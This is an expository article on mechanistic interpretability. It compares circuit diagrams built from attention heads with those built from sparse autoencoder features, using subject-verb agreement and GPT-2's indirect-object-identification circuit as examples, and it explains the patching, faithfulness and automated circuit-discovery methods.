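# Attention-head circuits and feature circuits: how readable the nodes are and how large the diagram is

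## What a circuit is and what its nodes can be

In neural network research, a circuit is a part of a network's computation that accounts for one behaviour, such as choosing "is" over "are" after a singular subject. Researchers draw it as a graph whose nodes are units of the network and whose edges are the measured effects of those units on one another. Circuit research is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what algorithms trained networks run. Most recent work is on language models, which take a text and assign a probability to every possible next word.

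Drawing a circuit starts with choosing its nodes, such as attention heads or sparse features. Attention heads are components built into the model, and GPT-2 small, a much-studied early model, has only 144 of them. Graphs of heads are small, but one head may do several unrelated jobs. A second network learns sparse features from the model's internal activity, and researchers hope that each feature represents a single concept. Features are easier to name than heads, but a short prompt can activate thousands of them.

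### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the next steps in a way that later circuit work builds on. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to it. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer can affect later layers only through what it adds to this sum.

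Attention layers move information between positions. Each consists of several heads that run in parallel and add their outputs separately, which is why it makes sense to treat a single head as a node. A head first computes a score for every pair of a current token i and an earlier (or the same) token j. Leaving out a scaling constant, the score is

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the residual streams at the two positions and W_QK is a matrix that the model learned in training. A function called softmax turns the scores for token i into weights Aᵢⱼ that add up to one. The head then adds to position i the vector

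Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ

with a second learned matrix, W_OV. The first matrix fixes where the head attends, and researchers call that part the QK circuit. The second fixes what the head moves once it attends there, and that part is the OV circuit. If an experimenter records the weights Aᵢⱼ in one run of the model and holds them fixed in another, everything a head does becomes linear. Graphs of features depend heavily on this trick.

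The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers sit between the attention layers and process each position separately. They are made up of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed output vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. Each layer typically has four neurons for each dimension of the residual stream.

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability. Circuit studies often track the difference between two logits, such as those of "is" and "are". Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can multiply a single component's output by the final matrix to find how much that component directly adds to the difference, ignoring a normalisation step.

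### One sentence with three kinds of node

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, treat a model as a graph whose nodes are terms in its computation (neurons, attention heads, token vectors) and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. They point out that this definition is coarser than an older one, in which the nodes were features, which are meaningful directions in the model's activations (the numbers it computes on a given text). Both definitions are in use, and they give quite different diagrams of the same behaviour.

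The verb after "The key to the cabinet" should be "is", and the verb after "The keys to the cabinet" should be "are". The nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular in both cases, so it can't determine which verb is correct. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) breaks the task into three parts: store whether the subject is singular or plural, carry that information to the position where the model predicts the verb, and promote the matching verb form.

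When the nodes are heads, the diagram has one main node, because in the fully trained Pythia-1b, a small open model, a single head carries most of the number signal from "key" to "cabinet". *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) reports much the same arrangement in Google's Gemma 2B, where head 7 of layer 13 had the largest effect in both English and Spanish. That head's output differs between singular and plural subjects mainly along one direction. Adding the direction from English sentences to the head's output on Spanish ones changed the predicted verb from singular to plural. The diagram is therefore little more than "key → head → is", which shows how the number signal is carried but omits the other two jobs.

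Neurons account for some of what is missing. In Gemma 2B, neuron 2069 in the layer 13 MLP takes part of its input from that head. When the subject is plural, the head's output pushes the neuron's activation positive, and the neuron's output vector raises the logits of "are" and "were". A singular subject pushes the activation negative, which raises the logits of "is" and "has". In Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues captured the main channel for subject-verb agreement with 18 neurons and one head.

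*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) diagrams subject-verb agreement in the still smaller Pythia-70M, using features as nodes. Some nodes detect the number of the main subject, some detect the boundary of a phrase like "to the cabinet", and others promote singular or plural verb forms. Number information takes two routes: a generic one that promotes matching verbs directly, and one that uses the boundary detectors to bring the information to the end of the intervening phrase. A reader can follow this almost without a caption. The three diagrams give a fair idea of what each kind of node looks like, although they come from different models and so do not show one mechanism at three levels of detail.

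### Polysemantic units and superposition

A node is easy to label if it is monosemantic, meaning it has one describable role on all inputs. Many heads and neurons are polysemantic, with several unrelated roles. Neuron 2069 is mildly polysemantic because its negative activations promote "is" and "has", but also a few plural verbs from other languages, such as the Italian "sembrano".

Heads have the problem too. Elhage and colleagues describe a head that helps a one-layer model complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK circuit makes the tokens "in" and "at" attend back to "keep". The OV circuit raises "mind" and "bay" whenever the head attends to "keep", whichever token is attending. The head must therefore also raise the wrong completions, "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This error is harmless, but it means no single phrase describes the head.

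The leading explanation for why models mix roles like this is superposition, the idea that models represent more concepts than they have units, so the concepts must share units. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress a list of concepts into fewer dimensions and then recover it. Three equally important and equally rare concepts fit best in two dimensions when placed at the corners of an equilateral triangle.

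The arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. Let the two dimensions be two neurons, and suppose the concepts are "plural subject", "French text" and "computer code". Give them the directions

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The first neuron now responds to all three concepts and the second to two of them, so both are polysemantic. The concepts can still be recovered. If only "plural subject" is present, the activation is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into 1, 0 and 0, the correct values. If "plural subject" and "French text" occur together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and both come out at half strength. If all three occur, the directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0). The scheme is useful only when concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent most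 of the time and few occur together.

That demonstration used synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how much of it carries over to real networks. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. If a model stores two concepts along perpendicular directions, each tilted 45 degrees from the neurons' axes, both neurons will be polysemantic, but rotating the axes would give each concept its own axis. No rotation can do this when there are more concepts than dimensions, so researchers then need a set of directions larger than the model's number of units.

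### Features from an auxiliary network

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that looks for such a set. It takes an activation x from the model and rewrites it as

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a feature's direction, a vector of length one that stays the same for every input. The number fᵢ(x) measures how active the feature is on this input, and for most features it is zero. The vector b is a constant offset, and ε(x) is the error, the part of x that the SAE does not reconstruct. Training penalises both the size of the error and the total activity of the features, so the SAE has to reconstruct x from only a few features. Marks and colleagues gave their SAEs 64 features for every dimension of x.

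Their errors still accounted for between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance of the activations, and dropping them would change what the model does. The circuit therefore includes the error as a separate node, which affects the output like any other node but has no label.

A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. The transcoder's features therefore replace the layer's nonlinear computation, so researchers can trace direct effects from one feature to the next across the MLP.

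### How to test what a node does

A circuit diagram is a claim about cause and effect, usually tested by intervening on the model while it runs. The crudest intervention is ablation, which removes a node's contribution. Zero ablation sets the node's output to zero, an arbitrary value, even though later parts of the model may depend on the node's usual output as a kind of constant. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of texts, which removes only the part that varies from text to text.

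Activation patching is more selective than deleting an activation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The activations on that prompt carry many facts, including that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence asks for a place. Deleting an activation may damage all of these, while replacing it with the activation from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark.

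For the agreement sentence the procedure goes like this. The experimenter runs the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and saves its activations. The second run is on "The key to the cabinet", but with one node's activation overwritten by the saved one. Then the experimenter looks at a metric m, here the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The change is the node's indirect effect:

IE = m(x | do(a = a′)) − m(x)

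where x is the second sentence, a the node's own activation and a′ the saved one. If m goes from −3 to −1 when the experimenter patches a particular head, that head's effect is 2, and it clearly carries information about number.

The direction of the patch affects which nodes appear to belong to the circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron turns the combination into the answer. Patching activations from random words into the "Nobel Peace" prompt breaks the behaviour at the token vectors, the head and the neuron, so all of them look necessary. Patching activations from the "Nobel Peace" prompt into a random prompt restores the behaviour only at the neuron, because its output already incorporates the earlier steps, so a circuit drawn from this experiment alone would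 have one node.

Patching a node changes the input of every later node that depends on it, while patching an edge changes the input of only one of those nodes, as *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) explains. Researchers can use edge patching to find out whether a head affects the output directly or through a neuron in between.

### Faithfulness and the complement test

Once a circuit is complete on paper, researchers test it as a whole. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit. Marks and colleagues define it as

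faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the average metric for the intact model M, m(C) is the average with every node outside the circuit C mean-ablated, and m(∅) is the average with all nodes mean-ablated. If these are 3.0, 2.3 and 0.2, the faithfulness is (2.3 − 0.2)/(3.0 − 0.2) = 0.75.

In the complement test, the experimenter instead ablates the circuit, leaves the rest of the model intact, and uses the result in place of m(C). A score near zero means the behaviour is gone. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the right answer, and a researcher has found only one. That mechanism has a faithfulness of 1, but ablating it leaves the other to produce the answer, so the complement test also gives 1, which shows that the circuit is incomplete.

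A low complement score is weak evidence on its own, because ablating one indispensable head might reduce agreement to chance even though that head is far from the whole mechanism. The two tests together provide much stronger evidence.

Marks and colleagues call the complement test "completeness", but Wang and colleagues use that word for a stricter requirement, that the circuit and the full model behave alike after the removal of any subset of the circuit's nodes. The complement test covers only the case where all of them are removed. A circuit of 26 nodes has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only test a sample. For a single component, it is hard to say what the complement includes, so instead of ablating it, Yao and colleagues measure how much the verb prediction changes when they swap the component's activations between the singular and the plural sentence.

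All of these scores depend on which parts of the model the experimenter chose to ablate. Wang and colleagues left all the MLP layers intact when they tested their circuit of heads, so their faithfulness score describes the heads working with those layers. The model fails at their task without the MLPs after the first layer.

### The trade-off between short diagrams and short labels

Pythia-1b has 128 attention heads, 8 in each of its 16 layers, and 131,072 neurons. A diagram with coarse nodes such as heads is small, but each node needs a long explanation of where it attends, what it writes, which sentences it does this on, and what it does on other text. Finer nodes need shorter labels but make the diagram larger.

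In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) rejected whole heads and MLP layers as nodes because such large components play many unrelated roles. They used transcoder features instead, which often have labels of two or three words. About a hundred of these features are active at each token, and the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Discarding the less important parts often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, still too many to take in at once.

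Small units can still need long labels, as polysemantic neurons show. A diagram made of small units can also be small, since Yao and colleagues needed only 18 of Pythia-1b's 131,072 neurons, plus one attention head, to account for most of the model's subject-verb agreement.

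## Circuits made of attention heads

The best-known circuit of attention heads, which Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small, accounts for indirect object identification (IOI). Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. A simple rule gives the right answer: find the names, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains.

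Wang and colleagues generated test sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. The average difference between the two logits was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Researchers still use the task to try out new methods, as *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) does with sparse features.

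### Tracing the answer back through the heads

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. They looked for heads that affect the answer directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. Their tool was path patching, which measures the effect of one head on one chosen receiver. For a head h it takes four runs of the model:

1. Run the IOI sentence and save every head's output.
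2. Run a sentence with the same grammar but three different names ("When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave…"), and save every head's output again. No name repeats here, so the sentence has no right answer.
3. Run the IOI sentence with every head fixed at its output from the first run, except h, which gets its output from the second. Save the value that the receiver would now have.
4. Run the IOI sentence once more, overwrite only the receiver with that saved value, and measure the logit difference.

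Because the other heads stay fixed in the third run, h can affect the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLP layers. If the logit difference drops a lot, the model depends on that connection.

With the final residual stream as the receiver, only a few late heads had a large effect on the logit difference. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered it sharply. (Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.) At the last word of the sentence, these heads attend mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59. To find out what they do with the name, Wang and colleagues multiplied the residual stream at each name by the head's OV matrix and then by the model's final matrix, which simulates a head that attends only to that name. The name was among the top five logits more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Wang and colleagues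 call these heads Name Mover Heads because they copy whatever name they attend to.

A head's attention depends on a query, computed from the attending token, and on keys, computed from the tokens it might attend to. To find out why the Name Movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John", Wang and colleagues used path patching with the Name Movers' queries as the receiver. This picked out four heads in layers 7 and 8, which they call S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for subject). At the last word, these heads attend mainly to the second "John", and their output makes the Name Movers attend less to the first one.

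The S-Inhibition Heads send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated the signals by patching in outputs from altered sentences, for example a sentence with "Mary" and the first "John" swapped. The results roughly fit a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 p + 0.99 t

Here p is 1 if the position signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed, while t is 1 if the name signal is intact, 0 if it comes from a random name, and −1 if it is reversed. With both signals intact, the formula gives 3.30, and the measured value was 3.55. With only the position signal reversed, it gives −1.32, and the measured value was −0.99. The negative values mean that the model now scores "John" higher. The heads therefore pass information mostly as a pointer to a position in the sentence.

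The pointer comes from earlier layers by two routes. Duplicate Token Heads attend from the second "John" directly to the first. The second route uses Induction Heads, which normally continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head at the second "A" attends to "B" and raises B's logit. This depends on a Previous Token Head, which has already written information about "A" at the position of "B". In the example sentence, the induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". The circuit uses only the position of "went", which shows where the first "John" was.

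Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of both groups of heads with outputs from sentences with altered positions. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88 per cent of the reduction they got from patching the S-Inhibition Heads themselves. Changing the repeated name while keeping its position had less than 8 per cent of that effect. They did not work out how the induction heads encode the position.

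The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Attention in the example | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" to first "John" | Records the name at the next position |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" to first "John" | Signals a repeated name and its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" to "went" | Sends the same signal by another route |
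| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last word to second "John" | Turns the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last word to "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | last word to "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | varies | Replaces missing Name Movers |

The negative heads were a surprise because they make the model worse at the task. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help make its predictions less confident, because the training loss is high for confident mistakes.

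This circuit contains 18 per cent of the model's 144 heads. However, each head matters only at certain words, and if we count each head separately at every token position, the circuit contains 1.1 per cent of these head-position pairs.

### Backup heads and missing parts

Wang and colleagues tested the 26-head circuit by replacing everything else in the attention layers with its average output on three-name sentences. The circuit kept 87 per cent of the logit difference. This figure is a plain ratio, whereas Marks and colleagues define faithfulness by first subtracting the score of the fully ablated model.

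A smaller circuit of 13 heads was just as faithful, with a logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's. It had no backup or negative heads and only the clearest examples of the duplicate-token and induction classes. Faithfulness alone would therefore not justify including the other 13 heads in the diagram.

The diagram includes the backup heads because they take over when the main heads are removed. Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers, expecting the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Heads that had previously contributed little now did the copying. Four of the eight backup heads behave much like weak Name Movers even in the intact model. The other four are more varied. Two attend equally to both names, and one seems to track the subject of the clause. The negative heads also changed, and one of them, head 10.7, began to increase the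 logit difference.

Wang and colleagues suggest that dropout could be responsible, but they did not test the idea. Dropout switches off random units during training, which favors models that still work when parts are missing.

Backup heads make ablation hard to interpret. A researcher who removed the Name Movers and saw a 5 per cent drop might reasonably conclude that they don't matter, although they contribute most to the correct answer in the intact model. A diagram that includes the backup heads can also make those heads look too important, because the model mostly doesn't use them unless it has been damaged.

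The faithfulness test failed to reveal more than the backup heads. In Wang and colleagues' stricter completeness test, the circuit and the full model still behaved alike after losing a random set of heads or a whole class. But a search for the most damaging combinations found sets whose removal made their logit differences diverge by as much as 3.09, nearly the size of the original logit difference. One such set contained two Name Movers, two induction heads and a Previous Token Head. The sets mixed classes in ways Wang and colleagues could not interpret, so it's unclear what the circuit lacks.

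### Finding circuits automatically

Finding the IOI circuit took a lot of manual work. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) break such work into three steps: choose a behaviour and a metric, choose the nodes, and patch repeatedly until only the necessary connections remain. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), automates the third step.

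ACDC begins with the full graph and works from the output back towards the input. At each node it tests the incoming edges one at a time. It replaces the activation that flows along an edge with the activation from a corrupted prompt, such as the three-name sentence, and compares the model's predictions with those of the intact model. The comparison uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which is zero when they are identical. The algorithm deletes the edge if

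D(M ‖ H without the edge) − D(M ‖ H) < τ

where M is the full model, H is what remains of the graph so far, and τ is a threshold that the researcher picks. For one IOI circuit Conmy and colleagues used τ = 0.0575. If the divergence stands at 0.20 and removing an edge raises it to 0.23, the edge goes. If it would rise to 0.30, the edge stays. Deleted edges remain corrupted during all later tests, so the order of testing can change the result.

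Conmy and colleagues first tried ACDC on behaviours that people had already studied by hand. In one of these, GPT-2 Small tends to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit ending greater than 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges for this behaviour. All 68 were in the circuit found by hand, and they covered all five types of component in it. But the researchers count 262 edges in that circuit, so ACDC recovered only about a quarter of them.

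On IOI, an eight-minute run on one GPU found nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified, but missed the negative heads. This failure is predictable if the metric is the logit difference, because removing a negative head improves the score. The KL divergence penalises any departure from the original model, so using it can recover these heads, but only at a much lower threshold. The run at that threshold kept 443 edges, including some to heads that Wang and colleagues did not describe.

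A third task shows more clearly what is lost when a graph is small. In it, a small model with four attention layers and no MLPs predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. Conmy and colleagues compared several circuits for this task, including one that other researchers had drawn by hand.

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence from the full model | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
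| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, low threshold | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC, selected on logit difference | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Drawn by hand | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC, high threshold | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |

The last two circuits are similar in size and structure, and Conmy and colleagues count the match as a success for the algorithm. But both have a negative logit difference, meaning that on average they give a wrong argument name a higher logit than the correct one. Agreement with a human's diagram is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has found the mechanism, because the human's diagram may be missing the same parts.

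ACDC is also slow on larger graphs, since every edge needs its own run. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate from calculus. For an edge with activation e on the clean prompt and e′ on the corrupted one, the estimated change in the metric L is

ΔL ≈ (e′ − e)ᵀ ∂L/∂e

Edge attribution patching scores each edge using the gradient ∂L/∂e, which measures how quickly the metric changes for small changes in the activation. A single backward pass computes this gradient for every edge, so scoring the whole graph takes only two forward passes and one backward pass. The researcher then keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores.

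The estimate assumes that the metric keeps changing at its initial rate. Suppose the corrupted activation is 4 units away and the metric begins to move by 0.5 per unit. The formula gives an effect of 2, but if the curve flattens, the real effect might be 1. Syed and colleagues found errors of about this size on the Python task, where the estimates were roughly twice the true effects and explained only 27 per cent of their variance. Edge attribution patching still matched the circuits found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, perhaps partly because it only needs to rank the edges roughly correctly. Syed and colleagues recommend using edge attribution patching to discard most edges and ACDC to test the rest. Later work by Michael Hanna and colleagues, described in *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), makes the circuits more faithful with integrated gradients, which averages the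 gradient over several points between the two activations.

A third approach learns which parts to keep. Conmy and colleagues adapted an older method, subnetwork probing, that gives each component a mask m between 0 and 1 and replaces its activation with

m · (clean activation) + (1 − m) · (corrupted activation)

Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to keep the predictions close to the original while switching off as many components as possible. At the end, each mask is rounded to 0 or 1. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, extend the idea to edges and to individual weights inside the heads. They also add a term for the complement test, which rewards masks that leave the rest of the model guessing at random. They report circuits that perform almost perfectly alone and whose removal ruins the model's performance. (They also argue that circuits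 from patching do badly under stricter ablation, a dispute about metrics that comes up later.)

Learning a mask may produce a subnetwork that performs the task even though the model never used it that way. Conmy and colleagues checked for this by running the methods on networks with scrambled weights, which have no real circuit to find. Subnetwork probing could improve its score even on these networks, especially when it replaced activations with zeros. Masking individual weights also loses one advantage of using heads as nodes, because each node is then an arbitrary-looking piece of a head.

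### The case for heads

Circuits of heads need no auxiliary network, so a researcher can download GPT-2 Small and start patching at once. The nodes are parts of the model itself, and the outputs of the heads in a layer add up exactly to the layer's output, so there is no error node. Sparse features only approximate that output. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) replaced GPT-2 Small's attention outputs with reconstructions from features, one layer at a time. The reconstructions recovered between 76 and 99 per cent of the performance lost when the layer's output is set to zero.

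One person can also keep the IOI diagram in mind, because it has only seven boxes and a reader can follow the name "John" from one to the next. The diagram also helps with prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name should make it choose the wrong one. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the share of cases in which the model ranked the wrong name higher rose from 0.7 to 23 per cent. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the share was 0.4 per cent. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this attack without the circuit.

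There are only seven boxes partly because researchers grouped the heads, though. When Conmy and colleagues wrote out the IOI circuit in full, with the MLPs included and each head's queries, keys and values as separate nodes, it had 1,041 edges. That is about 3 per cent of the model's edges, but still too many to read in a diagram. A circuit of heads is easy to read because researchers have merged similar heads and left out the MLPs.

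One view is that nearly monosemantic heads are good enough for circuit case studies, at least until better units exist. If a head spends most of its capacity on one job, its other jobs will interfere only slightly with a circuit built around that job, and the researcher's main conclusions will still be right. A head that does other jobs more often and more strongly would be a much bigger problem.

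A wrong label doesn't prove that a head has several roles. A unit labeled "golden retriever" might turn out to respond to any dog with floppy ears, in which case it always had one role and the label was too narrow. The negative heads in the IOI circuit may be like this. Conmy and colleagues point to a 2023 case study by Callum McDougall and colleagues. *Copy Suppression* examines a negative head in GPT-2 Small on ordinary text. Copy suppression means lowering the logit of a word that appeared earlier in the text when previous layers are already predicting it. In the IOI sentence, the Name Movers in layer 9 promote "Mary", which appeared earlier, and the negative heads in later layers push it back down. "Negative Name Mover" would then describe how one broad role looks on sentences about Mary and John. This would also make sense of the change in head 10.7 after the ablation, since without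 the Name Movers there is less copying to suppress.

### What heads do on ordinary text

The IOI experiments cover only 15 templates, so they can't show whether most heads are this tidy across all the text a model sees. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for looking at heads across ordinary text and applies it to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Some heads had a single role that was broader than its usual description. One induction head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", matching the rhyme, where a simpler induction head would match the word. Another head, known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, probably also has a single, more general role.

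A third head was a different matter. Earlier work had described it as a "line width" head, which helps the model keep track of how many characters it has written since the last line break. Luger and colleagues found that it does three things:

- It attends from one line break to a previous one, which is the behaviour researchers already knew about.
- It attends from the later part of a split word to the earlier part. The model reads "interpretability" as "interpret" and "ability", and the head attends from "ability" to "interpret".
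- It attends within years. The model reads "1776" as "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".

These three behaviours covered most of the examples Luger and colleagues looked at, and it's hard to think of one description that fits all three. They also plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions of greatest variation, and each behaviour formed its own cluster in all three plots. They treat such plots as a source of hypotheses, since clusters that look separate might have no effect on attention, but here the plots matched what they saw in the text.

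Even the label "years" was not quite right. When Luger and colleagues tried one year after another in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The model splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way, and the examples had suggested that the head handled all of them. An analysis of the features behind the attention had not revealed the cut-off either.

Controlled prompts can also mislead in the other direction, by making a head look simpler than it is. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities as being in a particular country, although one is not. In 98 per cent of the sentences, one head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the others. From these sentences alone, the head would seem to detect the odd one out, but in ordinary text many of its strongest examples didn't fit that description, and some had nothing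 to do with places.

These heads are case studies, and Luger and colleagues chose the line width head partly because its behaviours separated so cleanly. For an estimate of how common such heads are, the best source is Kissane and colleagues, who went through all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each attention layer, with the outputs of the layer's 12 heads joined into one long vector. Each feature direction is then also a long vector with one slice per head. The share of feature i that belongs to head k is the length of that head's slice divided by the total length of all the slices:

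hᵢₖ = ‖dᵢₖ‖ / Σⱼ ‖dᵢⱼ‖

If head k's slice has length 0.9 and the lengths of all the slices add up to 1.2, the head's share is 0.75. For each head, Kissane and colleagues examined the ten features in which that head had the largest share and judged whether the features had anything in common. They estimate that at least 90 per cent of the 144 heads, or about 130, are polysemantic.

The 90 per cent estimate rests on human judgement about ten features per head, so it could be off by a fair amount. It counts a head as polysemantic whether the head has one dominant role and two rare ones or ten equally common roles. The estimate rules out the idea that heads usually have exactly one role, but it doesn't show how often the main role is large enough to build a circuit on, which is what the defence of mostly monosemantic heads requires.

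A circuit diagram for one task can be correct even if its heads have other roles elsewhere. If the line width head helps to place line breaks, for example, a diagram of line breaking can include it. But the head's label may be wrong on other text, and ablating the head to change how the model breaks lines may also change how it reads dates. Sometimes a head has two roles within one task. In the Python model, a head in layer 1 does two different jobs at different token positions. The researchers who drew the circuit by hand saw this because they treated each position separately. ACDC could not separate the two jobs, because Conmy and colleagues gave each head the same nodes at every position.

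### Why a head can have several roles without superposition

Polysemantic neurons and polysemantic heads differ in how hard they are to decompose. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so a neuron that responds to both French text and computer code sends later layers the same vector in both cases. Those layers need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish French from code.

A head's output, W_OV xⱼ, can change direction depending on the token j it attends to. Suppose a head reads (1, 0) from the first part of a year and (0, 1) from the first part of a split word, and its OV matrix copies these numbers unchanged. It writes (1, 0) for years and (0, 1) for words. A later layer that reads only the first number will respond to years but not to words, without using any other head's output. By contrast, a neuron with the output vector (1, 1) that was equally active in the two cases would write the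 same vector both times.

In GPT-2 Small, one head's outputs can span 64 dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for unrelated roles. But a head can't separate two roles in which it attends to the same information. This is why the "keep … in mind" head from Elhage and colleagues also promotes "bay".

Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can be polysemantic without superposition but a neuron cannot. They use "superposition" whenever a neuron needs others to make its meaning clear. The narrower definition requires more features than units, so the 45-degree example of two neurons sharing two concepts doesn't count as superposition under it. The difference between heads and neurons holds under either definition, because a single head can keep its roles distinct and a single neuron can't.

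They have not determined whether the line width head involves superposition. They suggest splitting it properly by looking for the weights of three simpler heads that each have one of the behaviours and together reproduce the original's output. Some roles may also be spread over several heads, although they know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

When a head's roles point in different directions, a sparse autoencoder trained on attention outputs can in principle separate them and give each its own node. However, it also splits roles that didn't need splitting. "Continue the repeated pattern" describes an induction head well, but a feature has only one output direction, so each word the head might copy tends to get its own feature. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of these features, including one that only predicts that the next token is "board".

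## Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features

Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs only on attention layers. To draw circuits through a whole model, Marks and colleagues trained 19 SAEs on Pythia-70M: one for the initial token vectors, and one each for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in all six layers. Their circuits can trace a signal from a word in the sentence to the predicted verb through features and the part of the activations that the features miss.

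### From activations to a graph

Marks and colleagues replace each activation in the model with its SAE decomposition, including the SAE's reconstruction error. This leaves the model's output unchanged but makes each feature a separate number in the computation, so an experimenter can change one feature and see how the output changes. Each node is either one feature at one token position or the whole error of one SAE at one position.

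Marks and colleagues hold the error fixed while they measure each feature's effect. The error is the activation minus the reconstruction, so if it were recalculated after a feature changed, it would cancel the change, and every feature would appear to do nothing.

There are far too many features to patch one by one, so Marks and colleagues estimate each node's indirect effect with gradients. The cheaper estimate is attribution patching, which Syed and colleagues used for edges. For a node with activation a on one sentence and a′ on the paired sentence, it is

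IE ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a, with the gradient taken at a

Attribution patching can miss an effect entirely. Suppose a feature rises from 0 to 4, but a later neuron stays off until the feature passes 2, after which m rises by 0.5 per unit. The true effect is 1, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so the estimate is also zero.

Integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the gradient over N points between the two activations:

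IE ≈ (a′ − a) · (1/N) Σ ∂m/∂a, with the gradients taken at αa + (1 − α)a′ for α = 0, 1/N, …, (N − 1)/N

Marks and colleagues use N = 10. In the example, five of the ten points lie beyond 2, so the average gradient is 0.25 and the estimate is 1, which is correct. On Pythia-70M, they found that attribution patching gave accurate estimates for most nodes but underestimated those in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, so they used integrated gradients for the experiments. This takes more compute, because it needs ten gradients and nodes at different depths can't share a pass, but it is manageable with a model this small.

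The algorithm then keeps every node whose estimated effect is larger in size than a threshold T_N. Nodes that push towards the wrong verb stay in the graph too, as the negative heads do in the IOI circuit. For an edge from an earlier node u to a later node d, the estimate multiplies two gradients:

IE(u → d) ≈ ∂m/∂d · ∂d/∂u · (u′ − u)

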